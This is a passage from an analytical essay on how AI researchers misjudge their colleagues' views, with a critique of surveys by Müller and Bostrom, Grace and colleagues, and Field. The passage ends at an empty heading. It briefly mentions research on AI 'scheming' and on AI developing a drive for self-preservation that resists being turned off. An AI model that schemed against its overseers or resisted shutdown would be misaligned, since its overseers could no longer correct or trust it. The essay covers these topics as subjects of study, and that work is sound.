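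Recruiting through Twitter may have raised the predictions. If posts there favoured scaling, Twitter users would have guessed higher than colleagues who didn't use it, and the field as a whole would have guessed more accurately than this sample. The surplus of Americans probably narrowed the gap by raising actual support. Americans were about twice as likely as Europeans to say that a language model could understand language (61% against 31%), and people who said so were also more likely to believe in scaling. A more international sample might therefore have put actual support below 17%. The net effect is unclear, but these biases would have to be very large to explain a gap of 30 points.

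The wording may be a bigger problem. Michael and colleagues argue that vague or strong wording should affect people's own answers and their predictions of their colleagues' answers equally. But a respondent might notice the words "practically any important problem" when giving her own opinion, then imagine her colleagues responding to something looser, such as "scaling works".

### Later tests of peer prediction

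Nobody seems to have repeated the metasurvey, so it is unclear how researchers' beliefs about their field's views changed after ChatGPT. Other surveys have asked smaller sets of questions.

The survey most relevant to AI timelines covered about 125 researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) found that most respondents did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. Respondents were much better at predicting which research directions their colleagues considered promising. This may be because people can see what their colleagues work on, but hear about timelines mainly from those who like discussing them. The team recruited almost everyone through posts on two online forums, so the result may not hold for alignment researchers who don't use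 those forums.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked 67 experts how likely it was that computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040, and what the median answer would be in their own area of expertise. The 18 specialists in AI research and policy underestimated their group's median, predicting 32% on average when it was 50%. Philosophers, scientists and other academics were close, predicting 33% when their median was 35%. The seven professional forecasters overestimated theirs, predicting 30% when it was 15%, though seven people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

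Caviola and Saad suggest that the AI specialists may have misled one another by keeping their real expectations quiet in public. They also point out that the survey may have attracted people who found digital minds unusually plausible, in which case the specialists could have been right about their profession and wrong only about who had answered.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, found the opposite error on one of two questions. About half of the researchers estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and guessed their colleagues' median answer. Their average guess was 44%, but the true median was 25%. The others estimated the year by which such a system would be 50% likely to exist. Their median guess for their colleagues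 was 2050, which was exactly right.

AI researchers looked badly mistaken or well informed depending on how Dreksler and colleagues asked the question. The median guess about 2034 was 50%, which again suggests that people who are unsure choose the middle of a percentage scale. A question about years has no obvious middle. Anyone who repeats the metasurvey should therefore ask for predictions in more than one format and let people say they don't know.

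### What a wrong picture changes

People who think they are alone in an opinion may keep quiet, which makes others who share it feel alone too. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling "a little uneasy" about giving 65% in an earlier survey to outcomes that respected peers would probably put at 10%. The commenter gave the honest figure anyway, and remembered the survey as anonymous. Giving that figure in a signed post or a job interview would be harder.

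Some people go further and adopt the opinion that seems popular. Lerman and colleagues consider a simple rule by which people adopt an opinion once more than half of their contacts hold it. In the ten-person field with Ada and Ben as believers, all eight doubters would convert at once without seeing any new evidence. If Cleo and Dan held the opinion instead, it would not spread at all. Real researchers also read papers and test models, so the rule is far too crude to predict what they will do, but it shows how much can depend on which two people start with an opinion.

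Wrong beliefs about the field's views can also affect what people study. Michael and colleagues worry that junior researchers will avoid topics they consider important because they expect reviewers to disagree. A student who wanted to combine language models with cognitive science in 2022 might have chosen a safer project, unaware that most of her likely reviewers wanted more such work. But this work may also have been scarce because, as Michael and colleagues suggest, many researchers liked the idea of borrowing from other fields without knowing how to get results from it.

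People's forecasts get worse when they sensibly give weight to their colleagues' opinions but are wrong about what those opinions are. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance to AI with subjective experience by 2034, and averages her estimate with her field's. If she believes the field's median is 44%, the average guess in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, she will report 27%. If she knew that the true median was 25%, she would report 17.5%. Forecasters can also use guesses about other people's opinions to improve a group's forecast, but that takes more than averaging.

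### Whether the majority was right

These surveys can't show who was right about AI. The view of scaling that the large majority doubted in 2022, and imagined their colleagues held, could still be right. The survey's statement about scaling covers the whole century, so it remains open. Michael and colleagues noted in 2023 that training on more data had brought further gains but that the best models also relied on new techniques, so both sides could cite those models as evidence.

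Predicting other people's opinions well doesn't prove good judgement either. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity in which participants also predicted each other's forecasts. Among superforecasters, who have a proven record in forecasting tournaments, the fifth who predicted others' forecasts best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among subject experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the better predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. But false consensus would produce the same pattern. If most participants give low estimates and everyone assumes that others think roughly as they do, the people with high estimates will predict their peers badly, even if the risk is high.

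Sometimes a field's actual median forecast is wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute concluded from new results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A researcher who had guessed that median correctly and adopted it as her own forecast would have made the same mistake.

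## Distrust between camps

An echo chamber differs from a bubble in that its members have learned to distrust outsiders. A survey can correct a researcher's mistaken belief about what her colleagues think, but it won't help much if she already knows what another group thinks and has learned to see its members as salesmen, cranks or amateurs. People who disagree about AI often accuse each other of this kind of distrust.

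### Three camps and their complaints

One camp expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, within a decade or so. Many of its members work at AI companies or in AI safety, and some belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Another camp expects slower change because its members doubt that current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or expect firms and governments to adopt AI slowly. A third camp studies the harm AI does today, for example through biased hiring software, and its members often think that companies exaggerate AI progress. The camps overlap, so a specialist in biased hiring software might well expect superintelligence by 2035.

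People who study AI's present harms often complain that worrying about unlikely future catastrophes is a distraction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises their argument that it takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. The paper cites the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who argued in *Wired* that effective altruism promotes a dangerous brand of AI safety. The objection concerns the other camp's priorities, and it could be right even if superintelligence were close.

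Other complaints directly concern the first camp's credibility. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe papers arguing that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works better than it often does. They also quote a paper observing that experts who stress AI's inevitability tend to be the ones who would gain from government support for it.

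Academics who expect slower change often distrust the first camp's standards of evidence. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, has written that some claims on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, lead established academics to think its users know little and are overconfident. Safety researchers also distrust each other. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) misguided and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

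The first camp tends to accuse the others of ignorance. Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, argues that expertise in computer vision doesn't make someone an expert in AI safety (quoted in Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere. He was explaining why conferences are too slow for his field, but by the same reasoning, anyone who relies on conference papers looks out of date.

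Researchers who study the present harms of AI also face the complaint that engineers can't build anything from a call for "justice". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report a harsher complaint, that these researchers are "AI capability deniers" working on problems that don't matter to humanity's long-term future.

### When it is fair to discount someone

Suppose an employee of an AI company says that its new model can do a month of an engineer's work. A listener who thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false can update with Bayes' rule:

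odds afterwards = odds before × P(he says it if true) ÷ P(he says it if false)

A listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's new model is good, and then an employee of the company says it is. If the employee would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the statement multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the listener should raise the chance to 60%. If an independent tester said the same, and would do so 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, the listener should raise it to 90%. If the employee would say so regardless, the listener should stay at 50%. The listener should go below 50% only if the company praises bad models more often than good ones, yet people sometimes treat a company's praise as a reason to think a model is bad.

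Financial interest can therefore justify discounting claims that serve it, but not claims that go against it, and readers who dismiss both can't learn anything from an interested party. A former OpenAI researcher told *Transformer* that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. That is a reason to doubt the optimistic claims and to give extra credit to any pessimistic ones that met the higher bar. *Transformer* has an interest too, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a leading funder of AI safety. Readers therefore have less reason to discount a *Transformer* article that criticises AI safety's insularity than one that flatters the field.

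Someone's ignorance of current tools is a good reason to discount their opinion of what AI can do, but not their opinion of how organisations adopt it. They can easily remedy that ignorance by using the tools. But if every critic who tries the latest model hears that the next, unreleased one is what really matters, no amount of experience will get critics' opinions taken seriously.

Technical skill matters more for some claims than for others. A sociologist who has never trained a model may be unable to judge why one fails, but can still count how many qualified applicants it rejected. Complaints about skill can be easy to check. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing accuse newcomers to mechanistic interpretability of rediscovering existing methods. Anyone can compare the new papers with the old ones, and the complaint doesn't apply to a newcomer who cites the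 earlier work and improves on it.

Ideology is the riskiest reason to dismiss what a person says, because it can explain away anything. It is more useful as a guide to where mistakes might be. A paper quoted in Transformer compares research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with flawed attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. It warns that researchers who worry about powerful AI may be too quick to interpret its behaviour as rogue. One could test this by asking people who don't know the hypothesis to label the same behaviour. The paper still takes the risk of scheming seriously and calls for better evidence of it.

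### Safety and ethics researchers as co-authors

Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. They labelled each author by combining the scores of that author's papers, and linked any two who had written a paper together. They left out people with only one paper.

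In this network, 83.1% of the links joined authors on the same side, a measure known as homophily. If two groups of roughly equal size had chosen co-authors at random, the figure would have been about 50%. Roytburg and Miller conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

Roytburg and Miller's own labels rule out that reading. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 27% were pure safety, 22% were pure ethics and 51% were mixed. A pure safety author could never have a link to a pure ethics author, because any joint paper would make at least one of them mixed, so homophily among pure authors alone would have been 100%. The links across the divide must involve mixed authors whom the calculation counted on one side or the other, by a rule that Roytburg and Miller don't give.

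Their other figures fit this explanation. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stayed within their own field. For every 100 links between safety researchers, there would then be about 77 between ethics researchers and 36 between the two fields. That puts 177 of the 213 links, or 83.1%, within a field, which leaves no room for links to a third group. Someone with six safety papers and five on fairness may therefore have been counted only as a safety researcher.

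Shared papers also raise homophily automatically, because a safety paper written by two people pushes both their labels toward safety. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling removes this effect, so the test can't show how much it contributed. They could have measured it by labelling each pair of co-authors using only the papers they didn't write together.

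The keywords also introduced errors, with false-positive rates in a trial of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, but the labels still came from the keywords, which included "testing" and "validation" for safety and "transparency" and "copyright" for ethics. A study of hate speech that mentioned validation could therefore count as mixed. Such errors might have hidden part of a real divide, but the true separation could also be smaller than 83.1%.

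Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their results show that the 5% refers to authors. The 5% of authors with the most links lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. They still lay on 86.4% when the labels were shuffled, so nearly all of this concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, whatever their field.

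The distances between researchers don't show a simple split between safety and ethics either. Within five steps through the network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels. But pairs of ethics researchers were even less likely to be connected within five steps, at 15.0%.

Roytburg and Miller describe their findings as a measure of social and institutional separation. Even with perfect labels, the findings wouldn't measure distrust, because researchers can have other reasons for rarely writing papers together, as heart surgeons and dermatologists do.

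Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh came closer to measuring distrust by examining how AI ethics and AI safety papers treat each other's field. They used a language model to score 3,536 papers, about half from each field, on how much they engaged with the other field and how far they combined the two. Only 32 papers (1.48% of the ethics papers and 0.34% of the safety papers) were classified as "radical confrontation", which means engaging with the other field mainly to reject it. Far more papers, 75% in ethics and 60% in safety, never mentioned the other field.

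Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put 95.4% of the papers in a category they call disengagement and describe as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't show whether anyone refused. A paper about helping a robot cope with unfamiliar lighting would fall into this category because it has nothing to do with ethics. Scoring the papers also required judgement. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves, and agreement was modest until they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores.

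In the 163 papers outside that category, a language model recorded 1,254 stances towards particular risks and remedies. About 71% were endorsements, 26% were qualified, and just over 1% were rejections. The published literature therefore looks more like two bubbles than two echo chambers. People may be ruder on social media and forums, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't study, because reviewers discourage insults in papers.

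### What Field's survey found

Field asked AI experts about their beliefs and their knowledge of AI safety. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists.

Respondents' ratings of nine statements formed two clusters. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that we could always turn it off and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Many respondents didn't fit neatly into either cluster. Overall, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic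 risks and 43% said people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. In the results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, about 16% knew it a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Since some of that 63% had heard of it, the total share who had was more than 37%. The abstract mistakenly gives this share as 21%.

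Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. There was a larger gap between respondents who were familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and those who were not. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

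Field suggests that people may worry less because they haven't encountered the arguments for concern. If so, they are in a bubble, and explaining those arguments well should make them more concerned. But low concern could also be why they don't know the arguments. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to learn the vocabulary of people preparing for it.

Membership of the AI safety community could also produce both familiarity with safety terms and concern about catastrophic risks. Members learn the terms at work, and many joined because they were already worried. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that also funded the survey. Their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. Even this small group could produce much of the correlation. If safety researchers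 averaged 3.5 on the survey's 0–4 familiarity scale and everyone else averaged 1.2, with a standard deviation of 1.3 within each group, the overall correlation would be about −0.19 even with no correlation within either group. Field could test this by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers.

He ran an experiment that bears on the first explanation. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *Wired* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

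Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per text. With groups of that size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.84 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect for a five-minute reading. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

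Among the respondents who explained what they disliked about the texts, one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another wrote that nobody with a scientific brain would extrapolate from a graph. The second objection is too sweeping, but the respondent did give a reason, which was that a trend can reach a plateau. Someone could answer that with evidence about what drives the trend. The word "usual" in the first complaint suggests that the respondent had already formed an opinion of such warnings.

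The worried respondents knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts than the others did, so each side could say, with some justification, that the other had not read enough.

### The echo-chamber charge on the EA Forum

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, have argued that believers in short timelines form an echo chamber. The critics say these believers mostly debate people who share their basic outlook, so they see a dispute over whether AGI is three or seven years away as vigorous disagreement.

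Transformer's reporting partly supports this. Many safety researchers share funders, offices, friends and partners in a few cities. When Krueger asked non-academic researchers why they didn't publish at academic venues, one answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

Some members disagree by much more than four years. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that AGI isn't extremely likely in the next ten years, debating a colleague who largely accepts AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. Tsvi's earlier post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, gives a median date of around 2075. It appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, where people can become members only by earning the trust of existing ones. This suggests that the community doesn't shut out doubts about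 short timelines.

An echo chamber requires its members to distrust outsiders. The critics say that members ridicule well-informed opponents such as Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who doubts that language models will lead to AGI. Defenders reply that LeCun's public arguments are weak and that new models soon disproved some of his claims. A record of wrong claims about what models can't do is a fair reason to discount the next such claim, but not to ignore his arguments about what kind of system would work better.

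One researcher who shares LeCun's doubts wrote on the forum about raising them with a couple of dozen safety researchers at an EA conference in early 2025. Nearly all were keen to hear why he thought current models wouldn't scale up to AGI, and most soon offered substantive counterarguments. A few newcomers had never considered the possibility. A critic replied that this proved the community was insular. That was true of the newcomers, who were in a bubble, but the interest shown by the others counts against an echo chamber. However, people may be more polite to a colleague at a conference than to a stranger online.

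*When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced* criticizes the safety community from the opposite direction. It claims that AGI will cause human extinction by default, that the problem is unsolvable, and that the community treats anyone who says so as a defeatist or a crank. The community may be intolerant of views at both extremes, or its members may have found both sets of arguments unconvincing. Complaints like these can't show which is true, because anyone who fails to persuade a group can accuse it of being closed-minded.

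The critics also argue that AGI forecasts depend on intuition, and that intuitions spread. Someone hears respected colleagues say five years, then three, and lowers her estimate without learning anything new about AI. Defenders point to the published calculations behind AI 2027. The critics answer that the inputs are still guesses, such as a judgement that some obstacle will take years rather than decades to overcome. They are right that a calculation can't be more reliable than its inputs, but publishing it at least lets a sceptic replace "years" with "decades" and see what changes.

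Critics of the effective altruism community also point to experts outside it. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) hopes that a crash in AI investment would lead to soul-searching in the community. The post prompted an argument about a survey in which 76% of experts thought the current approach to AI was unlikely to lead to AGI. One commenter agreed that the community overestimates how close AGI is, but pointed out that someone who calls an outcome "unlikely" may still give it a 10% chance, which would be enough to justify preparing for it.

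The commenter is right about the word "unlikely", and experts who doubt the current approach may also expect a better one soon. But a 10% chance wouldn't support a belief that AGI will probably arrive by 2030, so the reply is a better defense of the community's work than of its timelines. A crash wouldn't resolve the disagreement either, since investors can lose a lot of money on a technology that works.

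The critics make a good case that many believers in short timelines hear too little from outsiders, but their evidence that believers systematically distrust outsiders is much weaker and consists mainly of anecdotes about rudeness.

### The same test for sceptics

Sceptics can also make their views nearly impossible to correct. In 2025, a critic of short timelines on the EA Forum put the chance of AGI by 2030 well below 0.1%. Starting from 0.1%, reaching even odds would take evidence about 1,000 times more likely if AGI were coming by then than if it weren't, so a year of strong AI progress would barely change the estimate. It also implies at least as much confidence as most of the forecasts the critic was disputing.

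Sceptics can also protect their view by replacing each test that AI passes. In the same debate, the critic cited AI's low scores on the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles. A commenter objected that models had largely solved the previous version, which its designer, François Chollet, had once presented as a measure of human-like fluid intelligence. The critic replied that Chollet had always described the puzzles as easy for people, and that passing them was only a small step. Replacing a test can be reasonable, because a test may turn out to measure less than people hoped. Postponing a forecast of AGI, as believers usually do after a missed date, can be reasonable too. In both cases it helps to write down beforehand what a pass or a missed date would show.

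Academic sceptics have at least changed their behaviour. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", while Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Members of a true echo chamber would have found reasons to keep ignoring it. But academics may have been drawn by funding rather than persuaded by the arguments. In a 2024 paper about mechanistic interpretability, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that there is "free pizza", that students need advisors and that funders need people to fund.

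The equivalent check for researchers who study present harms is whether they keep testing new systems. Some of them showed that products on sale didn't do what their vendors promised, but that is weak evidence about a system released four years later. A researcher who assumes that the new system also fails has stopped checking. So has a safety researcher who assumes that every ethics paper is by an "AI capability denier", an assumption they could test by reading a few.

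## Who joins a community and who answers a survey

Members of a group can agree without having persuaded one another. If researchers who already expect AGI soon are more likely to join a community that discusses it, its members will on average expect AGI sooner than the rest of the field, even if none of them ever changes their mind. A difference that comes from who joins a group is called a selection effect.

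Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and 100 of them, or 10%, expect AGI soon. Half of these believers join a community, but only a tenth of the other 900 do, so believers are five times as likely to join. The community then has 50 believers and 90 others, which makes it 36% believers on its first day. The general rule is

odds inside the group = odds in the field × how many times likelier believers are to join

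In the example, the odds are 1/9 × 5 = 5/9, which is the same 36%. Because each filter multiplies the odds, several weak filters can have the same effect as a strong one. If believers are only 1.5 times as likely as others to get through each of four steps, such as choosing the field, choosing an employer, getting an invitation and staying, the combined ratio is 1.5⁴, or about 5.

A self-selected group can still be right. The believers may have joined because, unlike their colleagues, they had tested the latest models. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the volunteers who answered the previous year's forecasting survey were about right on benchmark scores, although they underestimated AI companies' revenue. But if 50 people already agreed before they met, bringing them together adds no evidence for their view.

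### From choosing a field to leaving a job

People choose AI safety work largely for its purpose, so selection by belief should be strong there. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has an obvious reason to take the job, while someone who finds the idea silly would be working on a problem they don't believe in. Others may join for the salary or the mathematics and only start worrying later. Asking applicants for their forecasts before they start would distinguish those who were already worried from those who became worried on the job, which is very hard to do afterwards.

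The same difficulty arises among AI researchers in general. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Those who had thought a lot about the issue gave a median 9% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the risk may have made them more worried, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

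One of the paper's tables shows a much wider gap on a similar question. Of people who had thought a lot, 71% gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of people who had thought little. Those figures are hard to believe, because only 38% of all respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Both results could be true only if almost nobody who had thought a moderate amount gave such outcomes that high a chance.

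Temperament may also matter. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that optimists and pessimists about AI differ in mood rather than on technical points, and has attributed his own fears to being "mildly depressed" (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). If he is right, people form much of their outlook before they join a community.

Choice of employer seems to sort people by opinion less than one might expect. In the 2023 survey, researchers in industry and academia both gave extremely bad outcomes a median chance of 5%. But "industry" includes far more than the few companies trying to build AGI, where opinions could be quite different. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatures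 show that many people at these companies are concerned, but not what share of the staff they make up, because the list leaves out everyone who declined to sign.

An employer can also select for short timelines by accident. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Employees of a company that hires heavily from Asian universities might therefore have unusually short timelines.

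Organisers of meetings and panels tend to invite people they have heard of. For a panel it questions repeatedly, the Forecasting Research Institute approached the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, according to Gizmodo. This favours well-known experts, but fame may have little effect on AI timelines. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference in timelines between four groups of respondents divided by number of citations, though each group had only about 60 people.

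People can also leave a community. Hinton quit Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI, but one resignation can't show whether worried employees leave AI companies more often than others do. If they do, this could greatly reduce the share of staff who are worried. Suppose that 30% of a company's staff are worried, that 20% of the worried and 10% of the others leave each year, and that the company hires nobody and nobody changes their mind. After five years, only 19% of the remaining staff are worried. Someone who surveyed the company at the start and the end might wrongly conclude that working there had reassured people.

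### How answering a survey selects people

Suppose that 30% of the researchers in a field are believers, and that 20% of believers answer a questionnaire, compared with 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 researchers, 60 believers and 70 others reply, so 46% of the answers come from believers. This filter compounds the effect of the earlier ones. In the earlier example, believers made up 10% of the field but 36% of the community. If that community received the same questionnaire, believers would supply 53% of its answers.

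The bias arises because believers reply at a higher rate than the others, not because the overall response rate among the 1,000 researchers is only 13%. If every believer and half of the others had replied, the rate would have been 65%, and 46% of the answers would still have come from believers. A high rate helps only by limiting how lopsided the response can be. If 90% of the field replied, believers could supply at most a third of the answers, even if every believer replied. The 10% who replied to Field's survey could therefore be representative, but this is hard to show without knowing what the other 90% think.

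### Pressing people who didn't answer

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of the first such machine.

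| Group | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of far surpassing humans within 30 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% |

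People from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted supplied 68% of the answers. Participants in the AGI conferences, who wanted researchers to return to the goal of general intelligence, were the most likely to reply and had the shortest timelines. The median estimate was 2040 for both the AGI group and all respondents combined, and 2048 or later for every other group.

Fisher and Severini object that people who answer a question about when AGI will arrive almost certainly think the question is worth asking. They suspect that these surveys overrepresented believers in the "singularity", a point after which humans can no longer control technological change. They also suspect that Bostrom made those believers' assumptions seem scientific by citing the surveys in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The table partly supports them. The most-cited authors, few of whom probably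 knew Müller or Bostrom, gave a date only ten years later than the AGI group did, but they were much less confident about what would happen next.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI's promises for decades, refused to answer the survey. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he replied. He declined because he considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided, which was an opinion Müller and Bostrom wanted to measure. Their letter to the most-cited authors had asked people to answer even if they thought the exercise was futile.

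Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and emailed them personally to press for a response. Three answered. The two most-cited authors gave dates that averaged 2025, 25 years before their group's median. The participant from the philosophy conference gave a date at least 35 years after that group's median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had no support for the worry that non-respondents expected a later date, but acknowledged that the sample was very small.

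The other 25 still didn't answer, and people who reply after a personal email may not share Dreyfus's views. Among the 100 most-cited authors, about 15 gave a date of 2050 or earlier, about 14 gave a later date or said never, and 71 didn't reply. If all 100 had answered, the share saying 2050 or earlier could have been anywhere from about 15% to 86%.

Müller and Bostrom also left some sceptics who did answer out of their averages, because they excluded answers of "never". This made little difference to the dates for a 50% chance, since only 7 people answered "never" for that. But 28 people said the chance would never reach 90%. Counting their answers as later than any date would probably have pushed the median year for a 90% chance past the published 2075.

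### The survey of 2,778 AI authors

Grace and colleagues tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they answered. They looked for everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and emailed 18,459 working addresses. They described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. After a trial in which a $50 reward substantially raised the response rate, they offered it to everyone. 15% replied, and 95% of those finished the survey.

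They then looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. The abstract's statement that most groups responded at similar rates understates these differences.

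Underrepresenting a group biases a survey's results only if the missing members would have answered differently from the people who replied. In most groups, the members who replied gave much the same answers as everyone else. The exception was researchers in Asia, who were 84% as likely as average to reply. Respondents who had studied there expected human-level AI earlier, so a more complete sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. This reasoning assumes that the people in each group who didn't reply think like those who did, which public information can't confirm.

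When Grace summarised the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on a forum, a commenter objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. Grace answered this kind of criticism in an *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey. Her best argument is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or something similar, the same as the whole sample. A large turnout of committed AI safety researchers therefore can't explain that median. But uninterested researchers who answered for the $50 payment may still differ from uninterested researchers who didn't answer.

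In 2022 Grace also tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its concern about AI risk. The response rate was 8–9% whichever logos she used. She calls this trial informal, and similar response rates don't show that the same kinds of people replied. A logo could attract ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics without changing the total number of replies.

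In 2024 she invited non-respondents to explain why they had declined. Only twelve of the tens of thousands did. Like Dreyfus, two of them stayed out partly because of their beliefs. They wanted to prevent harm they expected from such surveys, which they thought might encourage people to campaign for slower AI progress or draw attention away from "systemic problems".

Grace's defence is weaker for timelines than for risk. Invitees could not tell from the invitation that the survey asked about extinction, but they could tell that it was about future progress, so anyone who thought such forecasts worthless could have ignored it for that reason.

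The survey's timelines are now dated. In aggregate, respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred in the year and a half to October 2026. How Grace and colleagues asked the question affected the answers more than any response bias they detected. People asked to name a year for a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the answers of people asked to give probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

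AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace was still describing its results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Many researchers may have changed their minds, but the questions differed, and a change in who answered could also have raised the figure.

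### Telling selection from influence

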